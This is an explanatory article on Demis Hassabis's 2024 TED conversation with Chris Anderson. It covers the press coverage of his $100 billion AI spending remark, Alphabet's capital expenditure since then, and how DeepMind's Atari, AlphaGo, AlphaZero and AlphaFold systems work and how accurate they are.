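# Demis Hassabis's 2024 TED conversation on AlphaFold and the path to AGI

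## The conversation, its setting and the press coverage

Demis Hassabis's 2024 TED conversation is a 25-minute recorded interview about what artificial intelligence can do for science and where the technology is heading. Hassabis was then chief executive of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Chris Anderson, head of TED, the non-profit that runs the TED conferences, interviewed him on stage in Vancouver on 15 April 2024 at TED2024, the conference's fortieth-anniversary edition. On 29 April TED released the video on YouTube and the audio as an episode of its podcast TED Talks Daily, *How AI is unlocking the secrets of nature and the universe* (2024). The Singju Post, a website independent of TED, has published a full transcript.

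TED also has an older recording of Hassabis that is easy to confuse with this one. The TED Interview's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis on the future of AI* is a 49-minute podcast episode from 28 July 2022. The author Steven Johnson hosted it, and The Next Big Idea, a podcast that carried the same episode, credits him by name. Both recordings cover game-playing programs and protein folding, but much of what Anderson wanted to discuss on stage was the competition that followed OpenAI's release of its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, four months after the podcast.

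### Hassabis and DeepMind

Hassabis came to AI through chess. At about nine he captained England's under-11 team, and at training camps in the mid-1980s the children practised against early plastic chess computers. Hassabis told Anderson that he was less absorbed by the chess than by the fact that someone had programmed a lump of plastic to play it so well. He went on to develop video games and then work in neuroscience, according to McDowell (2026), who wrote up a later conversation with him at Stanford.

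In 2010 Hassabis founded DeepMind with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. According to McDowell, the pitch to investors had two steps: solve intelligence, then "use it to solve everything else". Google bought the company in 2014. On stage Hassabis said one reason for the sale was computing power, because DeepMind expected to need a lot of it and Google had the most computers. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other large AI research group, Google Brain, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined laboratory. In *Google DeepMind*, Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet, told employees that the change would speed up the company's progress in AI.

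Hassabis won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry six months after the TED conversation. According to the Indian Institute of Science's *Fireside Chat* (2026), one half of the prize went to David Baker for computational protein design, and Hassabis and his DeepMind colleague John Jumper shared the other half for protein structure prediction.

On 5 August 2026, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced the change in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief technology officer, took over its operations as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai. Hassabis still leads Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company (Gizmodo, *Google DeepMind Boss Demis Hassabis Steps Down From CEO Role*).

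In a letter to staff quoted in 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (2026), Hassabis presented the move as a response to how near artificial general intelligence (AGI) had come, writing, "I feel it is close at hand." Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported that Google's next flagship model was months late and that several senior researchers, including Jumper, had left for competitors. Both accounts can be true, but the letter is weak evidence about how close AGI is, because Hassabis also had to explain a reshuffle during a bad summer.

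### Neural networks, training and AGI

The programs Hassabis described on stage are neural networks. A neural network passes its input, such as the pixels of a screen or the letters of a protein sequence, through layers of simple arithmetic. A large set of adjustable numbers, rather than rules written by a programmer as in an ordinary program, determines the output, which is useless if those numbers are random.

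Training searches for better values for a network's numbers. The network processes an example, and a training algorithm measures how far the output is from the right answer. The algorithm then calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each number would reduce the error, and adjusts them all slightly in the directions that would. After millions of repetitions, the network can often handle cases that weren't in its training examples. When there is no right answer to copy, as in a game, training can use a score instead of examples.

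Every repetition requires arithmetic, and large networks need an enormous amount of it. People in the field call this resource "compute", and the need for it is why the conversation about science turned at one point to the price of data centres.

Hassabis uses "AGI" for a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, a far higher bar than skill at chess or at predicting protein shapes. Neither speaker defined the term on stage, and the journalists who covered the session defined it in different ways. The Next Web's *Google will outpace Microsoft in AI investment, DeepMind CEO says* (2024) described AI that can match or surpass human abilities such as reasoning, planning and remembering. Quartz's definition was only human-level knowledge across a range of tasks. Techzine's *Deepmind CEO expects to spend more than $100 billion on AI* defined AGI as AI that outperforms humans in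 a wide range of tasks, and called the threshold "supposed and controversial". These differences matter when comparing forecasts of AGI, because a system might meet Quartz's definition years before it met Hassabis's.

### The argument on stage

Anderson began with something Hassabis had told *Time* magazine, that building AI looked like the fastest way to answer the big questions of philosophy and physics. Hassabis said physicists had made little progress on the fundamental laws in twenty or thirty years, so he had decided to build "the ultimate tool" to help them. He then turned to games, which DeepMind had used as a training ground because ideas can be tested on them quickly and the score shows whether a system is improving. DeepMind's programs moved from Atari games to Go and chess, but games, Hassabis said, "were only a means to an end". AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the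 shapes of proteins, was the first proof that the approach worked on a scientific problem. By then it had covered some 200 million proteins. Hassabis hoped that Isomorphic Labs would cut drug discovery "from years to maybe months".

Anderson then asked whether ChatGPT had pushed Google and its rivals into a contest that none of them would have chosen. Hassabis conceded that the public had found flawed systems useful sooner than DeepMind expected. He thought the current competition was probably acceptable, but that laboratories must collaborate more as AGI approaches and that the first AGI systems must have safe designs. At the end, he described all knowledge as a tree of which humanity knows a small part, and said that once AGI exists he would like to use it to study the fundamental nature of reality.

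He did not say when that would be. He argued by extrapolation, treating success at games as a reason to try proteins and success with proteins as a reason to expect much more. He has kept to that argument since. *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) records his conversation with James Manyika two years later about what computers can and cannot model in nature.

### The $100 billion remark

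Much of the press coverage focused on a figure of $100 billion. Anderson had brought up a supercomputer that Microsoft and OpenAI were reportedly planning for about that sum, which he said would draw around five gigawatts, as much as New York City. According to Quartz, the technology news site The Information had cited unnamed sources in its report on the data centre, known as "Stargate", which would house millions of AI chips and could cost up to $100 billion. Anderson asked, "Google, I presume is going to match this type of investment, right?" Hassabis answered that Google does not talk about specific numbers, and added, "I think we're investing more than that over time."

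That sentence is loose. It opens with "I think", gives no end date, and doesn't define what counts as investment. It is also in the present tense.

Bloomberg's story, which OODA Loop excerpted at length, quoted the answer correctly and noted that Hassabis gave no details. But its first sentence reported him as saying that Google "will spend more than $100 billion" on developing AI, and that version spread. The Irish newspaper Business Post ran the story under the headline *Google to spend over $100bn on AI says Deepmind chief executive*. GZERO Media described the spending as something Google "plans" to do. Eaton, in *Google Could Spend $100 Billion Going All-In on AI*, moved further from the original by writing that developing the next generation of AI could cost Google more than $100 billion, although Hassabis had put no price on any generation of AI.

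The Next Web's headline, which described Google as outpacing Microsoft, has a different fault. Hassabis compared Google's spending over an unstated period with the reported cost of one project, not the two companies' budgets. PYMNTS gave the most careful account in *DeepMind Head*, dating the session to Monday 15 April and writing in the headline that spending "could exceed" the figure.

Techzine also wrongly reported that Hassabis was answering questions from the audience, and wrote that "someone" had asked about Stargate. In the transcript, Anderson asked every question. The error probably arose because Bloomberg, which Techzine credited for part of the quotation, had written only that Hassabis "was asked" about the supercomputer, without naming Anderson.

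The coverage also tended to report the $100 billion figure without the reason Anderson raised it. He next asked whether a company with that much at stake, and a competitor ahead of it, would gamble on letting an AI rewrite its own code. The Next Web reported that exchange, as did Axios in *AI optimists crowd out doubters at TED* (2024). Axios also complained that the conference's AI talks mentioned the risks only briefly. Quartz noted that a month earlier Hassabis had told the *Financial Times* that the billions pouring into AI had brought hype "and maybe some grifting" with them.

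### What Alphabet has spent since

Alphabet's capital expenditure, the closest measure in its accounts, allows a rough test of the remark. Capital expenditure is the money a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings and machines. Alphabet's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2026), filed with the American securities regulator, gives $52.5 billion for 2024 and $91.4 billion for 2025. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) gives quarterly figures for 2026 of $35.7 billion, $44.9 billion and $51.4 billion, taken from the company's October results.

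| Period | Capital expenditure | Total since January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $52.5 billion | $52.5 billion |
| 2025 | $91.4 billion | $143.9 billion |
| January to September 2026 | $132.0 billion | $275.9 billion |
| October to December 2026, as planned | $63–73 billion | $339–349 billion |

The total since the start of 2024 passed $100 billion in the third quarter of 2025, about a year and a half after the conversation.

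Not all of this money went on AI. Alphabet states that its capital spending consists mainly of servers, network equipment and data centres, but these also run Search and YouTube and serve Google's cloud customers, and the total includes offices. Even if only half of it is counted as AI spending, the sum still passes $100 billion in the second quarter of 2026. The measure also excludes research and development, on which Alphabet spent $49.3 billion in 2024 and $61.1 billion in 2025. Much of that went on staff, and an unknown share was for AI. Also excluded is another $58.5 billion that Alphabet had committed by the end of 2025 to leases that had not yet begun, mostly for data centres.

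Hassabis was right on any reasonable reading, and the headline writers who turned his remark into a pledge were right by luck. The claim was not bold, because at its 2024 rate of spending Alphabet would have spent $100 billion in less than two years. These figures don't settle whether Google outspent Microsoft, which would also require Microsoft's accounts.

Alphabet's spending has risen faster than analysts or the company itself forecast. Alphabet's *2024 annual report* listed a planned investment of about $75 billion for 2025, but the company spent over $16 billion more than that. In February 2026, it announced that the year's spending could reach $185 billion, while analysts had expected $119.5 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet Plans Record Spending in Race to Win AI Customers* (2026). By July, Alphabet planned to spend $195–205 billion that year and more in 2027, S&P Global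 (2026) reported.

Alphabet's businesses no longer bring in enough cash to pay for its capital spending. According to Rijo, the company spent almost as much in the third quarter of 2026 as in all of 2024, and the quarter's spending came to 121% of its cash from operations. Alphabet more than covered the difference by issuing $28.7 billion of debt and selling $12.4 billion of new shares.

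## How the game-playing programs learned, and what carried over to science

Hassabis based his case on three game-playing programs: DeepMind's Atari system, AlphaGo and AlphaZero. Each used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network gets better through trial and error at earning a reward, such as points or a win. DeepMind published papers on all three, so readers can check most of what he told Anderson.

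### Atari

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks to play seven games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. The networks' input was the picture on the screen. DeepMind shrank each frame to 84 by 84 grey pixels and supplied the latest four together, since a single frame doesn't show which way a ball is moving. Hassabis's figure of 30,000 pixels is close to both the 33,600 pixels of the full screen and the 28,224 values in the four small frames.

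The output is one number for each joystick action the game allows. Each number, written Q(s, a), estimates the future reward from taking action a in situation s and then playing as well as possible. The program usually takes the action with the highest number.

An untrained network's estimates are worthless, but they improve because every step of play provides a little real information. The program takes an action, receives a reward r and arrives in a new situation, s′. Training then moves the old estimate towards this target:

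r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

The target is the reward just earned plus γ times the highest estimated value of any action in the new situation. The factor γ is slightly below 1, so later points count for less than immediate ones. Suppose an action earns 1 point, γ is 0.99, and the best action in the new situation has an estimated value of 5. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95. If the network's estimate was 5.2, it was 0.75 too low, and training adjusts the network slightly to raise it. Over millions of steps, the value of a reward spreads backwards from the scoring move to the moves that led to it.

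A program that always took the action it rated highest could miss better ones. DeepMind therefore made the program choose every action at random at first, then reduced the share of random actions to a tenth over the first million frames. The program also stored its last million frames and trained on random samples of them, because consecutive frames are too similar to learn from efficiently.

On stage, Hassabis told a story about Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a bat to knock bricks out of a wall. The program learned to send the ball round the back of the wall, which he called "the first time ever that our machine surprised us". Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* describes the same trick, in which the program dug a tunnel at one end of the wall so that the ball bounced around behind it and removed bricks from there. The update rule explains how the program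 learned this without a programmed strategy. A ball behind the wall earns many points in quick succession, and training carries that value back to the shots that open the tunnel.

Breakout was also one of the program's best games. Mnih and colleagues compared its average scores with those of an expert human player who had spent about two hours on each game:

| Game | Program | Human expert |
|---|---|---|
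| Breakout | 168 | 31 |
| Pong | 20 | −3 |
| Enduro | 470 | 368 |
| Beam Rider | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Space Invaders | 581 | 3,690 |
| Q*bert | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 1,705 | 28,010 |

The program beat the human at three games and lost badly at three others. Mnih and colleagues attributed those losses to the games' need for long-term strategies. When DeepMind extended the work to 49 games, the program outperformed earlier machine-learning methods on 43 and reached over 75% of a professional player's level on more than half, according to Google Research. A few games remained difficult for years. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning, dates success across 57 games to 2020, when researchers added a second controller to manage the learning.

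DeepMind used the same architecture and learning method for every game but trained a new network for each one. Hassabis's description of a system that starts with pixels and a score and works out the rest is accurate if it refers to learning one game at a time.

### AlphaGo

Go is a harder test because a player has to look ahead. A typical position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, while chess has roughly 35 legal moves per position and 80 moves per game. No computer can examine every possible continuation, and nobody had written a good formula for judging who is winning in the middle of a game.

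In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) used neural networks to avoid exhaustive search and to judge positions without a formula. A policy network gives each legal move in a position a probability, which narrows the search to plausible moves. A value network estimates who will win from a position, so the search can stop long before the end of the game.

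DeepMind first trained the policy network on 30 million positions from human games on an online Go server, until it could predict the expert's move 57% of the time, up from a previous best of 44.4%. In the next stage, called self-play, a copy of this network played against earlier versions of itself and adjusted its numbers to win more often. The improved copy beat the original in more than 80% of games. Finally, DeepMind used the stronger network to generate 30 million more positions and trained the value network to predict the winner from each one. Every position came from a different game because, in an earlier attempt with whole human games, the value network had memorised the results.

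During a match, AlphaGo combines the networks in a tree search. It follows a line of play from the current position, favouring moves that have turned out well so far and giving a bonus to moves that the policy network rates highly but the search has seldom tried. At the end of the line, it averages the value network's estimate with the result of a quick game played from there to the finish. It then updates its record of every move along the line and starts again. After many repetitions, it plays the move it has tried most often.

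The 2016 paper reported a 5–0 win over Fan Hui, the European champion. In March of that year AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, four games to one, as David Silver, the project's lead researcher, recalled in VentureBeat (2018). AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game went against centuries of human practice, and players have studied it since.

Hassabis told Anderson that AlphaGo "basically learned for itself" by playing millions of games. A minute later he added that it had started from human games, which is important because AlphaGo still relied on human examples when it beat Lee. Silver and colleagues found that the policy network trained only on human moves worked better inside the search than the stronger one that had gone through self-play, presumably because people consider a wider variety of good moves.

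### AlphaZero

AlphaZero dropped the human games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, started with a network of random numbers and the rules of the game. A single network does both of AlphaGo's jobs: for any position it produces a list of move probabilities, p, and an expected result, v, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. Training repeats a loop:

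1. AlphaZero plays a game against itself. Before each move it runs 800 simulated lines of play, guided by p and v, and records how often it tried each move. These shares, called π, are usually a better guide than p because they include the results of looking ahead.
2. It picks a move at random in proportion to π, so that its games vary.
3. When the game ends, the rules supply the result, z: −1, 0 for a draw, or +1.
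4. Training adjusts the network so that v comes closer to z and p comes closer to π.
5. The adjusted network plays the next games.

The fourth step minimises a quantity called the loss:

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the result. If the network gave a position 0.2 and the player went on to win, the penalty is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second penalises move probabilities that differ from what the search found. If the search favours the first of two possible moves by 80 to 20 and the network rates them equally, this term is about 0.69. It falls to its minimum of 0.50 when the network also favours the first move by 80 to 20. The last term discourages needlessly large values among the network's adjustable numbers, θ.

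The loop works because the search and the network improve each other. The network learns to predict immediately what the search needed 800 simulations to find, and the next search starts from that better prediction.

On stage, Anderson said that AlphaZero had taught itself chess in nine hours, and Hassabis described watching it go from random play in the morning to "the greatest chess-playing entity that's ever existed" by dinner. Training in chess did take about nine hours, and AlphaZero passed Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, after four. But DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips at once to play the games, and dozens more to train the network. Nine hours on 5,000 chips is 45,000 chip-hours, or about five years on a single chip. AlphaZero played 44 million games in those nine hours, about 1,360 every second.

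Hassabis's other figure, 24 hours from random play to better than world-champion level, fits the 2017 results. The final version, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues), appeared in *Science* a year later. In that paper, AlphaZero took 30 hours to overtake the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee, and its full training in Go lasted 13 days.

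Hassabis's claim that AlphaZero "could play any two-player game" is too broad. DeepMind had tested it on chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and trained a separate network for each. The search also needs exact rules, to simulate what follows from a move, and a board that both players can see in full, which rules out poker. DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), made the narrower claim of "potentially any perfect information game", meaning a game in which nothing is hidden.

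### The dispute over the Stockfish match

In the first match, in 2017, AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none. Chess programmers objected to the conditions. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, called the result "not particularly meaningful" in a statement to Chess.com, which a user reposted on the Lichess forum (Pineta, *Reaction from Stockfish Author (statement)*). Each program had exactly one minute per move, so Stockfish couldn't use its code for spending extra time on positions that need it. The version of Stockfish was a year old and ran with more parallel search threads than anyone had properly tested. The Register's *Checkmate* (2017) reported the same complaint about time, noting that most competitions give each player a total for the whole game. chess24 reported that critics also thought Stockfish had too little memory.

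These were fair objections, and DeepMind answered them with a longer match. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish ran in the configuration that had won a computer world championship. In 1,000 games, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew 839. It also beat a development version of Stockfish from January 2018 and a version with a strong library of opening moves.

AlphaZero also won the rematch, which established it as the stronger program at the time. Its score fell from 64% to 57.5%, counting draws as half a point. The hardware still differed, since AlphaZero ran on AI chips that Stockfish could not use. But AlphaZero's advantage came from choosing better which positions to examine. It examined about 60,000 a second to Stockfish's 60 million, and Silver and colleagues found that it won even with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

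### Root nodes and the tree of knowledge

Hassabis presented the chess result as a reason to "extrapolate to what it could then do in science". He pictures all knowledge as a tree, where solving what he calls a root node problem opens up a whole branch of research. His standard example is protein folding, and in his later conversation with Manyika he added fusion energy, weather, materials design and fundamental mathematics.

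Hassabis and Manyika discussed three conditions, besides importance, that make a problem suitable for AI: an enormous space of possible answers, a clear measure of success, and enough data to learn from or a simulator that can produce more. A year earlier, in a lecture reported in the University of Cambridge's *Driving scientific discovery with AI*, Hassabis had said that the work on both games and science made a huge search "tractable" by using a neural network to guide it towards the few answers worth considering.

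Go, protein structure prediction and formal mathematics all meet these conditions, but they meet the last one very differently:

| | Go | Protein shapes | Formal proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | About 10^170 positions | About 10^300 shapes for an average protein | Endless sequences of proof steps |
| Measure of success | Winning | Closeness to the measured shape | The proof checker accepts the proof |
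| Source of training material | The rules, which allow unlimited games | About 150,000 structures from laboratories | The checker, which can test any attempt |

The extrapolation from AlphaZero is weakest in the middle column. AlphaZero improved so fast because the rules of chess allowed every game it played to be scored automatically and without error. Nothing comparable exists for proteins. AlphaFold 2 learned without self-play, from structures that biologists had determined over some forty years, which Hassabis told Manyika were "just about enough data". In this respect AlphaFold resembles the first stage of AlphaGo, when a network learned to predict moves that human experts had already made.

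DeepMind therefore carried over more than a method from the games. It had experienced researchers, a great deal of computing power, and evidence that neural networks could find useful patterns in spaces too large to search exhaustively. AlphaFold's success shows that these can be enough when good data exist. But the speed of AlphaZero's progress is a poor guide to fields where each new piece of data requires an experiment.

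### From surfacing patterns to proving theorems

AlphaProof, DeepMind's program for proving mathematical statements, is a closer descendant of AlphaZero. It works in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The unproved statement corresponds to the board position, a proof step to a move, and a proof that the checker accepts to a win. There is no opponent, so AlphaProof practises on a large supply of problems instead of playing itself, but the reward is as clear and as easy to compute as in chess. In July 2024, three months after the TED conversation, DeepMind announced that AlphaProof and a companion program for geometry had solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal score.

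Hassabis told Manyika that the system translates a problem from ordinary language into a formal language, then keeps revising a proof until it is verifiably correct. He attributed this approach to Deep Think, a later Gemini model that reached gold-medal standard, but the note to that passage cites the AlphaProof paper.

In mathematics, AI has since gone beyond the role Hassabis described on stage. In The Singju Post's transcript, he says that AI will find patterns in more data than people can take in, and pass them to human scientists "to make sense of and make new hypotheses and conjectures". That fairly describes Go, where experts worked out why AlphaGo's strange 37th move was good, and biology, where scientists use AlphaFold's predictions as a starting point.

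It does not describe what OpenAI published on 8 September 2026. About 10,000 AI agents had spent 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, about the equations of fluid flow. They produced a computer-checked proof that a smooth outside force can drive the equations to infinite speeds, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). How much of the idea came from the agents is in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI adopted the method after hearing about unpublished work by Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

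Hassabis told Manyika that for "the next decade or so" AI would remain a tool, with human experts supplying the hypotheses, and that it might become more of a collaborator after that. Within the year, AI systems were doing work in mathematics that he had expected people to do. Hassabis considers asking the right question the hardest part of science, and he said that AI could not yet, for example, come up with a conjecture as good as the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI's agents solved one of those problems, Navier–Stokes, but mathematicians had posed it, so the case still fits this part of his forecast.

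## How AlphaFold predicts protein shapes, and what it has done for medicine

Proteins carry out most of the tasks in a living cell, from digesting food to fighting infection. Each protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids. There are twenty common kinds, so biologists can write the chain as a string of letters. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Most drugs work by fitting into a pocket on a protein's surface, so knowing the pocket's shape helps chemists choose which molecules to try.

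A protein's amino acid sequence is easy to read from its gene, but finding its shape by experiment can take years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reported that decades of laboratory work had produced structures covering 17% of the amino acids in human proteins.

### From letters to a shape

Anderson asked whether AlphaFold calculates a shape from the letters or learns from patterns in proteins whose shapes are already known. Hassabis replied with the project's history and didn't quite answer. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes AlphaFold 2's method, which does both.

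The program first searches genetic databases, one of which holds 2.2 billion sequences, for related proteins, mostly from other species. It lines up the relatives in a table called a multiple sequence alignment, with one row for each sequence and one column for each position in the chain. Columns that change together are a clue to the protein's shape. If the amino acids at positions 20 and 75 touch in the folded protein, a mutation that makes the first one bulkier may ruin the protein unless the second one shrinks. Across many species, the two positions therefore tend to change together. If laboratories have solved the shapes of close relatives, the program can use a few of those too.

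The first part of the neural network, the Evoformer, works on the alignment and on a second table with an entry for every pair of amino acids. For a protein of 384 amino acids, the second table has 384 × 384 = 147,456 entries, which come to encode the relative positions of the amino acids in each pair. The Evoformer has 48 blocks, and in each one the network uses the alignment to update the pair table and the pair table to adjust how it processes the alignment.

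Each block also adjusts the pairs in groups of three, because distances in a real object must fit together:

d(A, C) ≤ d(A, B) + d(B, C)

If A is 5 ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre) from B and B is 6 Å from C, then A and C are at most 11 Å apart. AlphaFold learned this rule through training. DeepMind did not impose it directly, but designed the calculation so that two sides of each triangle influence the third.

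The second part, the structure module, places the atoms. It treats each amino acid as a separate rigid piece, and all the pieces start at the same point, facing the same way. The module moves and turns them over several rounds. It can break the chain while doing so, which lets one region shift without dragging the others along. Small neural networks predict the angles of the side chains, the groups of atoms that stick out from the protein's backbone.

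AlphaFold then feeds the result back through the whole network to refine it, making four passes in all. Jumper and colleagues extracted the intermediate structure after every block. For one protein, LmrP, the final shape appeared within the first few blocks. For ORF8, from the virus that causes Covid-19, the network kept rearranging pieces of the protein almost to the end.

DeepMind trained the network on experimental structures released by April 2018. The main penalty in training compares predicted and true positions from the viewpoint of each amino acid in turn:

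penalty = average over all k and i of min(‖xᵢ − xᵢ*‖, cap)

Here xᵢ is the predicted position of atom i relative to amino acid k, and xᵢ* is its true position. The cap stops a few badly misplaced atoms from dominating the result. DeepMind then had the trained network predict structures for about 356,000 further sequences, kept the high-confidence predictions, and trained a new network on both these and the experimental structures. Training took about eleven days on 128 chip cores, much less hardware than the 5,000 chips used for AlphaZero.

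Anderson was right about the training, but in use AlphaFold does calculate a protein's coordinates, with arithmetic tuned on known structures rather than a simulation of the physics of folding. It also needs the sequences of related proteins, which Hassabis left out when he described predicting the structure "just from the amino acid sequence". Jumper and colleagues found that accuracy fell substantially when the alignment had fewer than about 30 related sequences.

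A later experiment by James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov suggests what the network may have learned. *AlphaFold two years on*, a review by Google DeepMind staff (Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool, 2024), describes how the pair gave AlphaFold decoy shapes but no related sequences. AlphaFold's confidence scores still ranked the decoys well by closeness to the true shape. Roney and Ovchinnikov proposed that the network had learned to assess whether a sequence suits a shape, and that it needs related sequences to find good candidate shapes.

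### How accurate the predictions are

The best evidence of AlphaFold's accuracy is CASP14, the 2020 round of a blind test held every two years. The organisers collect structures that laboratories have solved but not yet made public, give entrants the protein sequences, and compare their predictions with the experimental structures. Across 87 protein domains, which are self-contained sections of proteins, AlphaFold's median error was 0.96 Å, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method. AlphaFold's summed score was 244.0, while the runner-up, David Baker's group, scored 92.1, according to *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*.

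To compute the error, the assessor lays the prediction over the true structure, measures the distance d between the two positions of each amino acid's central carbon atom, and takes the square root of the average d². Jumper and colleagues left the worst-fitting 5% of amino acids out of this calculation.

Hassabis told Anderson that AlphaFold is accurate "to within the width of an atom on average". A carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide, so the claim holds for the median in CASP14, but it is shakier elsewhere. On 3,144 newer protein chains with no close relative in the training data, the median error was 1.46 Å. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, put DeepMind's median for recent structures at 2.3 Å when the worst 5% is also counted. Half the proteins have errors above the median, some of them far above it.

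Users therefore need to know which predictions to trust. AlphaFold gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, which estimates how well its distances to neighbouring amino acids will match an experiment. *Fold or flop* (2026) stresses that this score is purely local. Two halves of a protein can both score highly while sitting at the wrong angle to each other. A separate output, the predicted aligned error, helps users judge that risk.

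The table below combines three sources. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database in 2024* (Varadi, Bertoni and colleagues, 2023) explains how to read the scores. *The structural coverage of the human proteome before and after AlphaFold* (Porta-Pardo, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, 2022) measures how much of the human protein set falls in each score band. The last column gives the share of positions that Terwilliger and colleagues found to be more than 2 Å off.

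| pLDDT | How to read it | Share of human amino acids | Off by more than 2 Å |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 90 | Accurate enough to study binding sites | 39% | 10% |
| 70–90 | Backbone generally reliable | 24% | 22% (80–90), 33% (70–80) |
| 50–70 | Use with caution | 10% | 77% (all scores under 70) |
| Under 50 | Probably no fixed shape | 27% | Included above |

The European Bioinformatics Institute, which runs the database with DeepMind, estimated that about 35% of all 214 million predictions were as good as experimental structures and another 45% were good enough for many uses (Nature, 2022). The remaining 43 million or so were neither. Anderson said on stage that the experiment confirms the prediction "times 200 million", but this was wrong because researchers have done the experiment for only a tiny fraction of these proteins.

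### Hypotheses or answers?

Terwilliger and colleagues tested whether a prediction can replace an experiment. They compared AlphaFold's predictions with 102 maps of electron density, which X-ray crystallography uses to locate atoms, all made without influence from published models. The published models matched the maps with an average correlation of 0.86, and AlphaFold's predictions with 0.56. Some mismatch is natural because proteins flex, but even the parts AlphaFold predicted with the most confidence differed from the published models about twice as much as two crystals of the same protein differ from each other.

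Side chains matter most to drug designers because they line the pockets where drugs bind. At least 7% of the side chains that AlphaFold placed with moderate or high confidence clearly contradicted the experimental data, compared with 2% when a structure from one crystal was checked against data from another crystal of the same protein. AlphaFold was no more accurate on the amino acids that biologists had singled out as important in their papers. Terwilliger and colleagues concluded that predictions are "exceptionally useful hypotheses" whose details still need to be confirmed by experiment.

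Kovalevskiy and colleagues reply that conditions in a crystal differ from those in a cell. They cite a study that examined 904 human proteins in solution using nuclear magnetic resonance. AlphaFold's model fitted the data significantly better than the published structure in 30% of cases and worse in 2%. In another study, researchers chemically linked neighbouring parts of proteins inside human cells, and 92% of the links within a protein fitted AlphaFold's high-confidence models, compared with 89 to 99% for experimental structures.

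This is a good defence of the overall shapes, but a weaker one of the side chains in a binding pocket, where an error of an ångström or two can mislead a chemist. The defenders agree with the main point, that researchers should check less confident predictions against independent data. Google DeepMind (2021) itself warned at the release that predictions "will sometimes be in error".

Hassabis defined the protein-folding problem on stage as predicting a protein's final structure from its sequence. Jumper and colleagues more carefully called this one component of the problem. Another is how the chain folds into that structure. AlphaFold's intermediate structures are steps in a computation and aren't claimed to show that process. Many proteins also change shape as they work, but AlphaFold normally returns a single shape. Researchers can sometimes get others by using fewer sequences in the alignment.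 Kovalevskiy and colleagues list the effects of single mutations among the remaining gaps, which matters for medicine because a single mutation can cause disease. *Exploring the Power of Machine Learning in Analysing Protein–Protein Sequences* (2026) still lists movement and flexibility as unsolved.

### A billion years of PhD time

Hassabis said AlphaFold had saved "a billion years of PhD time". He multiplied 200 million proteins by the five years a doctoral student supposedly needs to solve one structure. This assumes that every prediction is as good as an experimental result. Only 35% are, and counting only those gives 350 million years. Five years is also at the slow end, since Jumper and colleagues say that solving a structure takes months to years.

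A bigger problem is that many of the 200 million structures are near-copies of one another. Varadi and colleagues describe an analysis that grouped the database by similarity and, after discarding fragments, ended with 2.3 million clusters of at least two structures. If one experiment were enough for each cluster, the saving would be 11.5 million years.

Laboratories were never going to determine 200 million protein structures by experiment. By 2021 the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimental structures, held just over 180,000 structures of some 55,000 distinct proteins, according to *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*. That was an average of 3,600 structures a year over the archive's fifty years, and at that rate 200 million would take more than 55,000 years. The modern pace is faster, but not by enough to change the conclusion. AlphaFold saved time only on proteins that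 somebody would otherwise have studied, and the number of those is unknown.

Hassabis also said that over a million and a half biologists, "almost every biologist in the world", had used AlphaFold. This figure probably came from the database's visitor count, which Kovalevskiy and colleagues put at 1.6 million unique visitors by January 2024. The count has since grown, but sources disagree on how much. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025* (Bertoni, Tsenkov and colleagues, 2025) reports 4.5 million total users of the website, while Labcompare's *1.7 Million Protein Complexes Added to AlphaFold Database*, about a March 2026 update, gives over 3.4 million. Neither figure shows how many biologists have used AlphaFold, because website visitors include students and people who are just curious, and one person may be counted twice.

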